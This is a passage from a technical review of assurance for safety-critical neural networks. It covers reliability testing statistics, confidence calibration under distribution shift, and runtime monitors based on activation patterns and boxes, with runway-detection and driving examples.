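The statistics of testing strengthen this objection. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that p is below one in a million, they need about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

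The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. The table shows what it would take to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation allows with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | Ten years |
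| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | A thousand years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this case at NASA in 1993 for conventional software. They considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

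Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could take a shortcut by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. For one program, the extrapolation reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Developers who retrain a network on its failures and extrapolate the trend would face the same difficulty. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

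Premise 1 can still hold despite this objection because it requires justified confidence, not necessarily a number. Reviewers can't trace requirements into a network's weights, so the test results have to support more of the case than they do for a conventional program. Some specialists therefore do want a number for networks. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating a network's errors as random failures and counting them against the system's allowance for dangerous random failures, as engineers do for worn-out parts. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) also makes the probability of failure its main measure of safety, although it acknowledges that such measures are controversial for conventional software.

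The reply limits what supporters of similarity checks can claim, because a check can't make up for a shortage of tests on familiar inputs, even if it is necessary for approval. If a perfect check removed every unfamiliar input, so that q was 0, the tests would only show that e_in is below about 3/n. Braband and Schäbe cite a rule for accepting a system on its service record, which requires 3 million failure-free hours at the lowest of four safety levels and 300 million at the highest. They report that such totals are hard to reach in practice.

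### What proofs and development records add to tests

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody tested, as in the motorway study by Cheng and colleagues. Where a network has a few inputs with clear meanings, such as altitude and speed, a proof might cover the whole permitted range. Premise 2, that confidence rests mainly on tests, is then false for the proved property, and engineers don't need to know whether an input is familiar for that property.

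For images, developers can usually prove much less. A typical property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every image close to a given one. "Close" might mean that no pixel differs from its original value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would cover faint camera noise but not snow, which changes many pixels by far more. A robust network can also be wrong, for example if it places the runway's corners on a taxiway in the given image and in every image close to it. Zhao and colleagues accept robustness proofs as evidence for low-level claims but consider them insufficient to justify the safety of a whole system.

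Their own proposal combines tests with evidence from development. An assessor first states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000, based on how the developers built and checked the network. Many probability distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the worst prediction, then updates it each time the system handles a demand without failing. The assessor can therefore take a good development record into account without being too optimistic.

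The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and that the mix of inputs stays the same. Zhao and colleagues describe changes in that mix as a major challenge for every safety argument based on field testing. Evidence from development can therefore raise confidence in e_in, but an assessor can't use it to predict what will happen when snow appears for the first time.

### Whether broader training data make unfamiliar inputs disappear

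Premise 3 isn't true of every system. A camera above a conveyor belt, with fixed lighting and one kind of product, may go for years without capturing an unfamiliar image. But developers don't control the conditions in which an airliner's camera operates. EASA adds that sensor limitations or failures can take an input outside the operational design domain (ODD), so a cracked lens could make even a familiar runway look unfamiliar.

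Collecting more varied data, for example by also filming in winter and at fifty more airports, would reduce q. In the illustration, reducing q from 1% to 0.1% lowers the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.13%, which is still far above the allowed rates. With e_out at 30%, unfamiliar images add less than 10⁻⁷ errors per image only if they make up fewer than about three in ten million images.

Developers can also start from a large network already trained on images from the web. CLIP, trained on a vast collection of captioned images, performs well on sketches and paintings, where older networks trained mostly on photographs do poorly. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirms that variety in the training data is critical to this, but finds that CLIP still fails on some kinds of image. Adding a kind of image to the training data also didn't always help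 CLIP recognize new objects in images of that kind. By analogy, pictures of snowy roads might not prepare a network for snowy runways.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) asked whether sketches and paintings were really unfamiliar to CLIP. In a web collection of about 200 million images, of the kind used to train CLIP, they found that at least 7.9%, or 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renderings. When they trained a new version on 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on renderings. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar images had come from training on similar ones.

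An earlier paper, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), seems to suggest the opposite. It reported that removing the training images most similar to the test images hardly reduced performance. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images in the reduced collection were still renderings. Removing near-copies of one dog sketch leaves many other sketches from which a network can still learn what sketches look like.

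It makes little difference to an airline whether a large network succeeds because its training covered snow (a small q) or because it copes with snow it has never seen (a small e_out). A reviewer needs to know which, because the test evidence applies only to conditions that somebody can identify. Identifying them is difficult with web data. To find out how many renderings the collection contained, the researchers labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained a separate network to sort the rest. At that network's ordinary settings, about a quarter of the images remained ambiguous. Large collections probably reduce q, but they also make it harder to say which inputs are familiar.

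### Whether the network's confidence gives the warning

If a network became unsure whenever an input was unfamiliar, its confidence score would be the similarity check and nobody would need another. Some networks have no such score. A basic runway finder reports four positions and nothing else, so premise 4 is true of it unless the engineers add an estimate of uncertainty. Classifiers usually do report one. They calculate a score f for each possible answer and convert the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

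confidence in answer k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network's confidence can be high even when an input is far from the training data. Their theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). The on-off settings of these units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%.

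When a network chooses between two answers, its confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. If the gap grows by 0.5 with each unit of distance, the confidence rises from 62% at a distance of 1 to 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though the more distant inputs provide no more evidence for the answer.

Pixel brightness can't go to infinity, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they showed pictures of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images. The drop was too small to be of much use, since a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

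The problem depends on the design of the network. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal confidence to all answers when an input is far from the data. They also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on random noise. This reduced average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26%, but confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to the training images but of other objects.

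These networks are old, and some newer ones behave better. Researchers usually judge a network's confidence by its calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and on versions of those images with blur, noise and other damage. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased. The newer ones were underconfident on undamaged images, and their calibration improved as the damage increased.

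This is the best evidence against premise 4, but the cause of the improvement limits what a developer can conclude from it. Damage to the images raised confidence relative to accuracy in the newer networks too, which happened to cancel their initial underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence with standard methods greatly improved calibration on ordinary images, but it made one of the newer networks, EVA, worse calibrated on the most severely damaged images. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from web photographs carried over poorly to four collections of medical images.

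*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines changes that occur in practice, such as a new hospital scanner or a different method of staining tissue. Across eight tasks, networks adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Averaging several networks improved calibration further. But methods that improved calibration on changed images often made it worse on familiar ones, so developers may have to accept less accurate confidence scores in everyday use.

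Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 pretrained networks, including recent ones, on classifying satellite and aerial images with artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. The fall is unsurprising, since the heaviest cloud covered the whole image, but almost all the networks remained overconfident. A useful confidence score would have fallen sharply along with accuracy. Allowing the networks to withhold their least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, and for the most overconfident networks, withholding answers lowered accuracy.

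Lehmann and colleagues tried three common remedies. Rescaling the confidence scores using clear images made almost no difference under cloud, and averaging five versions of the final layer helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with one designed to represent uncertainty roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The study is limited because the cloud was synthetic and the researchers trained only the final layers. Full retraining might have produced better confidence scores.

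Some of the 16 networks did far better than others under moderate cloud, but their calibration ranking on clear images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. A developer who has only familiar images therefore can't tell whether a network's confidence will fall when it should. Language models have a similar weakness. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improves their calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but calibration on those tasks "remains challenging". Premise 4 is therefore too pessimistic if it means that confidence never reveals an unfamiliar input, but current evidence supports the weaker claim that confidence is not a reliable sign of one.

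The premise is about the network's output, but the values inside the network may contain more information. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using these internal values instead of the final confidence to decide when to withhold an answer, although they leave open how well this would work.

### Restricting use or adding another sensor

The conclusion allows engineers to exclude unfamiliar inputs without a similarity check. They could approve the runway finder only for the ten airports in its training data, in clear summer daylight. Airport, date and visibility are easy to check, and the restriction would exclude the January snow and the fog, but not a new solar farm beside one of the ten runways. EASA describes monitoring the boundaries of permitted conditions as relatively simple for a short list of input values and much more complicated for an image. For a network with three or four numerical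 inputs, range checks might exclude most unfamiliar inputs. For a camera, restrictions reduce q by an amount that is hard to measure.

Another option is to compare the network's answer with a source that doesn't use the camera, such as radio guidance. If the two disagree, the system rejects the answer, whether or not the image resembles the training data. This also deals with ordinary errors, including the one on the taxiway image, which a similarity check would probably accept. Its value depends on how often the network and the other source fail together.

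Suppose engineers install a second network as the comparison, trained on the same images as the first. Each has a failure rate of about 0.4%, as in the illustration. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.004 × 0.004, or about 0.0016%, of images. But the same images are unfamiliar to both. Even if their errors are independent within each group of images, the share on which both are wrong is

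0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

This is more than fifty times the first figure. Zhao and colleagues warn about the same effect, noting that both channels of a two-channel system are likely to fail on a "hard" demand.

Butler and Finelli show why testing can't easily establish that two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the actual rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs are independent. In the best-known experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce.

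These results concern programs written from the same specification, so they are weaker evidence against comparing a camera with a radio receiver. A solar farm that misleads a vision network has no obvious effect on a radio signal. Some causes could still affect both, such as a power fault or an error in a shared airport database, and EASA asks developers to confirm that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Where a different kind of source is available and accurate enough, it can replace a similarity check and may work better. The claim that nobody should approve a network without a similarity check is therefore too strong as a general rule. The argument for a check is clearest where the network is the only source of the information, or where every alternative is likely to fail on the same inputs.

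### Missing evidence and probable error

When a similarity check flags an image as unfamiliar, engineers can conclude that the test evidence doesn't cover the image or, more strongly, that the network's answer is probably wrong. People who discuss out-of-distribution inputs often move from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one without giving a reason.

The premises support only the weak conclusion. They imply that e_out is unknown, but it could still be very low. For example, the runway finder has no test results for snow, yet it finds the right corners in the snow image. The strong conclusion is false even in the illustration, where unfamiliar images are 300 times as likely as familiar ones to cause an error, because the network still gets seven out of ten unfamiliar images right.

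A regulator can refuse approval on the weak conclusion alone, because the developer has to provide the evidence and there is none for these inputs. A developer who claims that adding a check makes the system safer must at least show that the network is wrong more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If e_out were 0.1%, the same as e_in, rejecting every unfamiliar image would leave the error rate among the remaining images unchanged, and the pilots would lose the camera's help on 1% of images. Experiments are needed to find out whether the error rates differ, and the answer may vary with the network and the measure of likeness.

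The consequences of a rejection also matter. Rejecting seven correct answers to stop three wrong ones may be worthwhile if the pilots can see the runway and continue by hand. It may not be if a rejection forces them to abandon the landing in bad weather with little fuel, and the developer would then need a much better estimate of e_out before deciding.

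## Checking a decision against activation patterns recorded in training

The values inside a network may reveal an unfamiliar input even when the confidence score does not. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed using these values to meet the need, in safety-critical uses, to know whether a network's decision is "supported by prior similarities in training". Their check records which nodes in one layer were on or off when the network processed each training image. In operation, it raises a warning if a new image produces a combination that is neither in the record nor close to anything in it.

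### Building the record

For any given image, each node in a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. If the layer's outputs are v₁ to v_d, its activation pattern is

(p(v₁), p(v₂), …, p(v_d)), where p(v) = 1 if v > 0, and 0 otherwise

Three nodes with outputs of 0.7, 0 and 2.1 give the pattern 101, where 1 marks a positive output. The patterns come from a layer close to the network's output, where nodes tend to respond to high-level features, such as a wheel, rather than to single edges. Each digit therefore roughly indicates whether one feature is present.

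For a network that sorts images into classes, the method has four steps:

1. After training, engineers run the network on all the training images once more.
2. Each time the network classifies an image of class c correctly, they add its pattern to the set for class c. They leave out the patterns of images that the network gets wrong.
3. They enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. The number of places in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
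4. In operation, the monitor compares the new image's pattern with the set for the class that the network has just chosen, and warns if the pattern is missing.

In the researchers' illustration, a network classifies a scooter as a car. The scooter's pattern is not in the set for cars, so the monitor warns that the answer may be wrong, even if the network's confidence is high. The runway finder reports positions instead of classes, so engineers could keep a single set of patterns from all the training images on which it located the corners accurately enough.

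The third step enlarges the sets because the training images produce only a sample of the patterns that ordinary images can produce. How far to enlarge them is the main design decision. Suppose a layer has three nodes and the training images of one class produced only the pattern 001. The algorithm enlarges the set by ignoring one node at a time. Ignoring the first node adds 101, ignoring the second adds 011, and ignoring the third adds 000. Together with 001, these patterns form the set for γ = 1. Repeating the step for γ = 2 adds 010, 100 and 111, so only 110 still causes a warning. At γ = 3 the set contains all eight patterns, so the monitor can never warn.

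Real layers have many more possible patterns. A layer of 40 nodes has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Each stored pattern adds 40 neighbours to the accepted set at γ = 1 and 820 at γ = 2.

### Searching the record and choosing the nodes

The researchers store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a structure for looking up a pattern one bit at a time that saves work by merging steps the patterns share. With the four patterns in the γ = 1 example, the third bit matters only if the first two differ, in which case the pattern is in the set only if the third bit is 1. If the first two bits are both 0, the pattern is in the set, and if they are both 1, it isn't.

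A lookup takes at most one step per node, however many patterns the set contains. Building the diagram is harder because its size depends on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is computationally intractable in general. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 nodes.

For a wider layer, they monitor only the nodes that matter most to the decision. They measure this by how much the score for class c changes when the node's output changes slightly:

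importance of node i = |∂(score for c) / ∂(output of node i)|

If the layer feeds directly into the final scores, a node's influence on a score is the size of the weight between them. With weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.01, engineers would monitor the first two nodes and ignore the third. This further enlarges the accepted set, because ignored nodes can take any value without causing a warning. The monitor therefore misses an unfamiliar feature that changes only those nodes.

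### Results for digits and traffic signs

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 98.81% of the validation images correctly, and the researchers monitored all 40 nodes of its last hidden layer. They reported the share of images that the monitor flagged and the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified. The product of these two figures, divided by the overall error rate of 1.19%, is the share of all errors that the monitor caught. At γ = 0, this is 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119, or about 69%. The last two columns of the table are calculations of this kind.

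| γ | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors flagged | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise the last row (γ = 2), where the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its warnings concern a real error. The network is then about 27 times as likely to be wrong on a flagged image as on an average one. But of the 119 errors the network makes in every 10,000 images, the monitor catches only 19, and it also raises 41 false alarms. Rejecting the flagged images only lowers the network's error rate from 1.19% to 1.01%. With γ = 0, the monitor catches 82 errors but raises 684 false alarms.

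The second experiment used photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The researchers built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched a quarter of the 84 nodes in the layer.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The share of errors caught can't be worked out in the same way from the network's overall error rate of 3.27%, because the result at γ = 0 would be 102%. The overall rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, whereas the figures in the table appear to cover only images relevant to the stop sign, and the paper doesn't give an error rate for those. The percentages fit a sample of 240 images, of which the monitor flagged 79, 36, 17 and 11 as γ rose, including 8, 7, 7 and 6 errors. If these counts are right, the figure of 54.54% comes from six errors in eleven images,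 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%. At γ = 3, the monitor would have caught six of at least eight errors, or at most three quarters.

In both experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. The results therefore show that new patterns are associated with errors on familiar kinds of image, but provide no evidence about snow, scooters or anything else absent from training. The researchers recommend using validation images to choose γ, raising it until a flagged image is likely to be misclassified. A developer who does this still needs a separate test set to measure how well the chosen monitor works.

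They also tried the method on part of a system that drives a car on motorways. Separate components detect vehicles and lanes, and a neural network uses the vehicle outlines and lane information to pick the vehicle directly in front or report that there is none. An error here could make the car follow the wrong vehicle or fail to brake. This is the only safety-critical example in the paper, and the researchers give no figures for it.

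### What a warning proves

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka claim a "sure guarantee" for their monitor. For each class, it stores the exact pattern of every correctly classified training image. A warning therefore means with certainty that none of those images produced the new pattern or any pattern that differs from it in at most γ places. The researchers expect this to make certification easier than a statistical method would, because road conditions will probably differ from those in any test set and undermine claims about probabilities.

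The guarantee holds, but it concerns patterns, and an ordinary image can produce a new pattern. All 684 false alarms among the digits at γ = 0 came from ordinary images with new patterns. Even a training image can cause a warning if the network misclassified it, because the researchers left such images out of the record. A warning therefore indicates an error only with some probability. The researchers acknowledge that the 31.66% figure applies in operation only if the mix of images stays the same, but a similarity check is needed most when the mix has changed.

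The absence of a warning does not guarantee that similar training data supports the decision. Many different images share a pattern, partly because the pattern records only whether a node is on, so outputs of 0.01 and 100 both count as 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies every node's output by ten, and the pattern stays the same in every layer. With bias terms, the proof by Hein and colleagues implies a similar problem, because the pattern stops changing once an input has moved far enough from the training data in a straight line. If that final pattern is in the record, the monitor accepts the input at any greater distance.

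Enlarging the set makes the absence of a warning even weaker evidence that training data supports the decision, because the monitor may accept a pattern that no training image produced. The guarantee for warnings still holds, even when γ is so large that the monitor never gives one and is therefore useless. For a safety case, the important number is how many wrong answers, such as the one on the taxiway image, the monitor fails to flag. That number has to come from tests.

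### Recording ranges instead of on-off states

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep more information about each node than whether it is on or off. For each class, they record the lowest and highest values that each monitored node reached on correctly classified training images. These ranges define a box with one dimension per node, and the monitor warns if any value falls outside its range. The method works with any activation function, while on-off patterns suit only ReLUs and similar units.

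Their small worked example has two nodes and two classes, here called A and B.

| Class | Values of the two nodes in training | Box |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52, and 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04, and 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose a new image gives the values (0.45, 0.33) and the network assigns it to class A. The box monitor rejects the answer because the second value, 0.33, is below the box's lower limit of 0.45 for that node. An on-off monitor would accept it, because both nodes are on, as they were for every training image in class A. The box monitor also rejects the values (45, 33), which have the same on-off pattern.

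A box has a different weakness because it limits each node's value separately. If the training values lie close to (1, 1) and (9, 9), the box that contains them also contains (1, 9) and a large empty space in the middle. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group each class's training values into clusters and draw a box around each one.

Boxes also take little memory to store and little time to search. Each needs two numbers per node, regardless of the number of training images. On the digits, a box monitor for four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images, while an on-off monitor for one layer took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check them. On a wider network, the on-off monitor ran out of memory when Henzinger and colleagues tried to include all 84 nodes of a layer.

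Unlike the 2018 experiments, theirs also tested networks on classes that were missing from the training data. For example, they trained a network on five digits and tested it on all ten. Enlarging the boxes reduced false alarms but let through more images from the unknown classes. In the experiment with five known and five unknown digits, the smallest enlargement that removed every false alarm was 9%. The researchers took this figure from the test results, so a developer could not assume that it would hold for other images.

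The researchers also prove a stronger guarantee than the one for on-off patterns. If no further image of a known class could enlarge that class's boxes, then any image that triggers a warning does not belong to the class the network chose. This condition is very hard to meet, because it covers images that nobody has collected. To simulate it, the researchers added the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because they were counted on those same images. For the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were so incomplete that the researchers enlarged them by 10%.

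*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes another way to reduce missed errors, in which the monitor also records the values from training images that the network got wrong. If a new image resembles only those images, that is a specific reason to doubt the network's decision, which a record of only correct decisions could not provide.

### When silence can carry a guarantee

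*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a second origin of box monitors. Researchers who wanted to prove properties of large networks devised the same kind of box at about the same time. Proofs about whole camera images are rarely practical, so these researchers start the proof at an inner layer and show that no combination of values inside the box can make the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. In operation, the monitor checks that the values are inside the box, and the proof applies as long as they are.

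The absence of a warning then proves something even for an unfamiliar image, but only about dangers that engineers can describe in terms of the network's output. For the runway finder, they might prove that it never reports a runway with its left and right edges swapped. They could not prove in this way that the corners are in the right place, because that depends on the image. The proof must also cover the empty space inside a box, which contains combinations of values that may never occur, and a single unsafe combination there makes it fail.

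### False alarms from small changes

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that false alarms became the main obstacle when the work moved from standard image collections to a vehicle on a laboratory track. Slight changes in daylight produced new activation patterns, although nothing unusual was happening. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving. At ten images a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

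Cheng's remedy is to record how the network could respond to slight changes in each training image. For every image, an algorithm calculates a range that is certain to contain each node's value when no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount Δ. If a node's range before the ReLU is 0.3 to 0.6, the node stays on and the monitor records a 1. If the range is −0.02 to 0.12, the node could be on or off, so the monitor accepts both. A box monitor uses these ranges instead of single values, which makes the box larger. The monitor then provably gives no warning for any input within Δ of a training image. Δ can also limit changes to the values at an inner layer instead of the pixels.

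On the track, the best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, and the new method reduced it to 0.125%. At ten images a second, the average time between false alarms would rise from 16 seconds to 80. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the study raised no false alarms but also gave hardly any warnings, so a low false alarm rate is weak evidence that a monitor works unless the developer also reports how often it detects real departures from training.

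### Larger networks

Later versions have removed the limit on the number of nodes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2023 method that stores all the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor instead of using decision diagrams. The processor compares a new pattern with many stored ones at once and counts the differences.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) extend boxes to modern image networks in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Many of these networks are convolutional, meaning each layer detects the same features at every position in the image. Recording every position separately would make the monitor react when an object merely moved. The researchers instead record three numbers for each feature: its lowest value, its highest value, and the fraction of positions where it is active. They also replace the yes-or-no result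 with a score that counts the values outside the nearest box. If the network's output does not clearly favor one class, they average the score over the likely classes, weighted by the network's confidence in each.

The box monitor was tested on how often it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, where 50% is guessing. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, it scored 95% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images and 79% when they were similar. The best competing method scored 97% and 81%. On two transformers, a newer type of image network, the monitor scored 82% and 83% on similar images, the best of the methods tested. It therefore still works on much larger networks than those of 2018, but unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data remain difficult.

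The choice of layers also affects what a monitor can detect. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, adding three earlier layers to the last one raised the figure for very different images from 83% to 90% but lowered it for similar images from 80% to 77%. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which similar images share with the training data. Developers might therefore choose different layers depending on whether they are worried about fog or solar farms.

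These larger monitors are also harder to explain to a reviewer. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that, in a fully connected ReLU network, the inputs a box accepts can form up to 2ⁿ separate pieces, where n is the number of monitored nodes whose range includes both positive and negative values. With 20 such nodes, that is up to about a million pieces. A reviewer can read the limits of the box but can't easily describe which images it accepts.

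Developers have also begun to use boxes outside vision. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses them to filter out questions beyond a language model's competence, attaching them to the small extra layers that developers train to adapt the model to a particular subject.

### Object detectors

A car's vision system usually has to find several objects in one image, and Dario and colleagues note that researchers have proposed very few monitors for this task compared with classification. *BAM* (2024) applies box monitors to this task. The detector finds objects and names them, then the monitor checks the internal values for each object and relabels unfamiliar objects as "out-of-distribution". Such a monitor can only check objects that the detector has reported, so it cannot catch a pedestrian that the detector overlooks.

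Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found a fault in how researchers had tested these monitors. The standard test images were supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects, but around 13% of the objects the detector found in them belonged to classes from its training. If the detector correctly reported a car and the monitor accepted the answer, the test counted this as an error. The monitors were therefore better than their published results suggested. Even so, Wu and colleagues regard them as only an incremental improvement and propose retraining the detector as well.

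Their method retrains the detector on objects that share features with the known classes, teaching it to treat these objects as background. This reduced false detections of unfamiliar objects by 91% for YOLO, a widely used detector, on a collection of driving images. In driving, however, a false detection may be safer than none. If a detector labels a camel on the road as a car, the vehicle will probably brake. A retrained detector that treats the camel as background won't report it, and a monitor that checks only reported objects can't warn about it either.

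Researchers working on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, have concentrated more on missed objects. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors lidar detectors over time, reviews earlier work in which the early layers of these detectors were more informative than the final ones. Lidar measurements are sparse, and the early layers preserve more detail about where each point lies. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka chose layers near the output because those represent high-level features, but that choice does not carry over to every sensor. Developers therefore have to test which layers reveal the errors that matter in their own system.

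## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a network gets wrong

Even a similarity check that recognised every unfamiliar image would be a poor way to tell whether the network's answers are right. It would accept the taxiway image, which the network gets wrong, and reject the snow image, which the network gets right. Some researchers therefore argue that monitors should detect errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Others argue that most existing checks don't measure familiarity. A developer who wants to defend a similarity check needs a separate answer to each criticism.

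### How many errors a perfect check would catch

Guérin and colleagues tested the first criticism by simulating a check that always identifies unfamiliar images correctly. They took three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers) and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with tiny changes meant to fool a network, known as adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each pairing, which gave 54 test cases. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count how many of the network's errors this removed.

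For new kinds of object, the perfect check caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. The rest occurred on familiar images. All of its rejections were justified, because none of the network's possible answers was correct for a new kind of object. For the other two kinds of change, the check missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers. In the brightness experiment described earlier, accuracy was 93.7% on the original pictures and 55.2% at a brightness factor of three. In a test with 10,000 original and 10,000 brightened pictures, a perfect check would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, and reject 5,520 correct answers.

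Such percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If q is again the share of unfamiliar inputs, and e_in and e_out are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then for a perfect check

share of errors caught = q·e_out / (q·e_out + (1 − q)·e_in)

and the share of rejections that stop an error is e_out. For new kinds of object, e_out is 100%. If the network errs on 6.3% of familiar images, a perfect check catches 94% of the errors when half of the images are unfamiliar, but only 14% when 1% of them are. In the earlier runway illustration, the figure is 75%. The figure of 93% therefore describes particular test sets, and a developer can't transfer it to an aircraft.

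Guérin and colleagues also compared how well six real monitors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones and how well they separated wrong answers from right ones. Different monitors did best in the two comparisons. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses a monitor by its published score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images may therefore choose the wrong one. The researchers recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, with unfamiliar images included in the test.

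Their experiments also support leaving misclassified training images out of the record, which the designers of the on-off and box monitors had done on intuition. For the box monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

### Whether existing checks measure familiarity

Li and colleagues make the second criticism, which is that most checks use a network trained only to tell the familiar classes apart. That training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. Their small experiment with dogs and cats, described earlier, could be a special case, so they also tested four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet.

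Researchers trained an extra classifier for each network on its internal values for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real monitors can't train on the unfamiliar images they will encounter, so this classifier's result approximates the best that any check using those values could do. On the harder image collections, even this classifier couldn't fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A much larger network, trained on images from across the internet, still had an error of more than 5% that no choice of monitor could remove.

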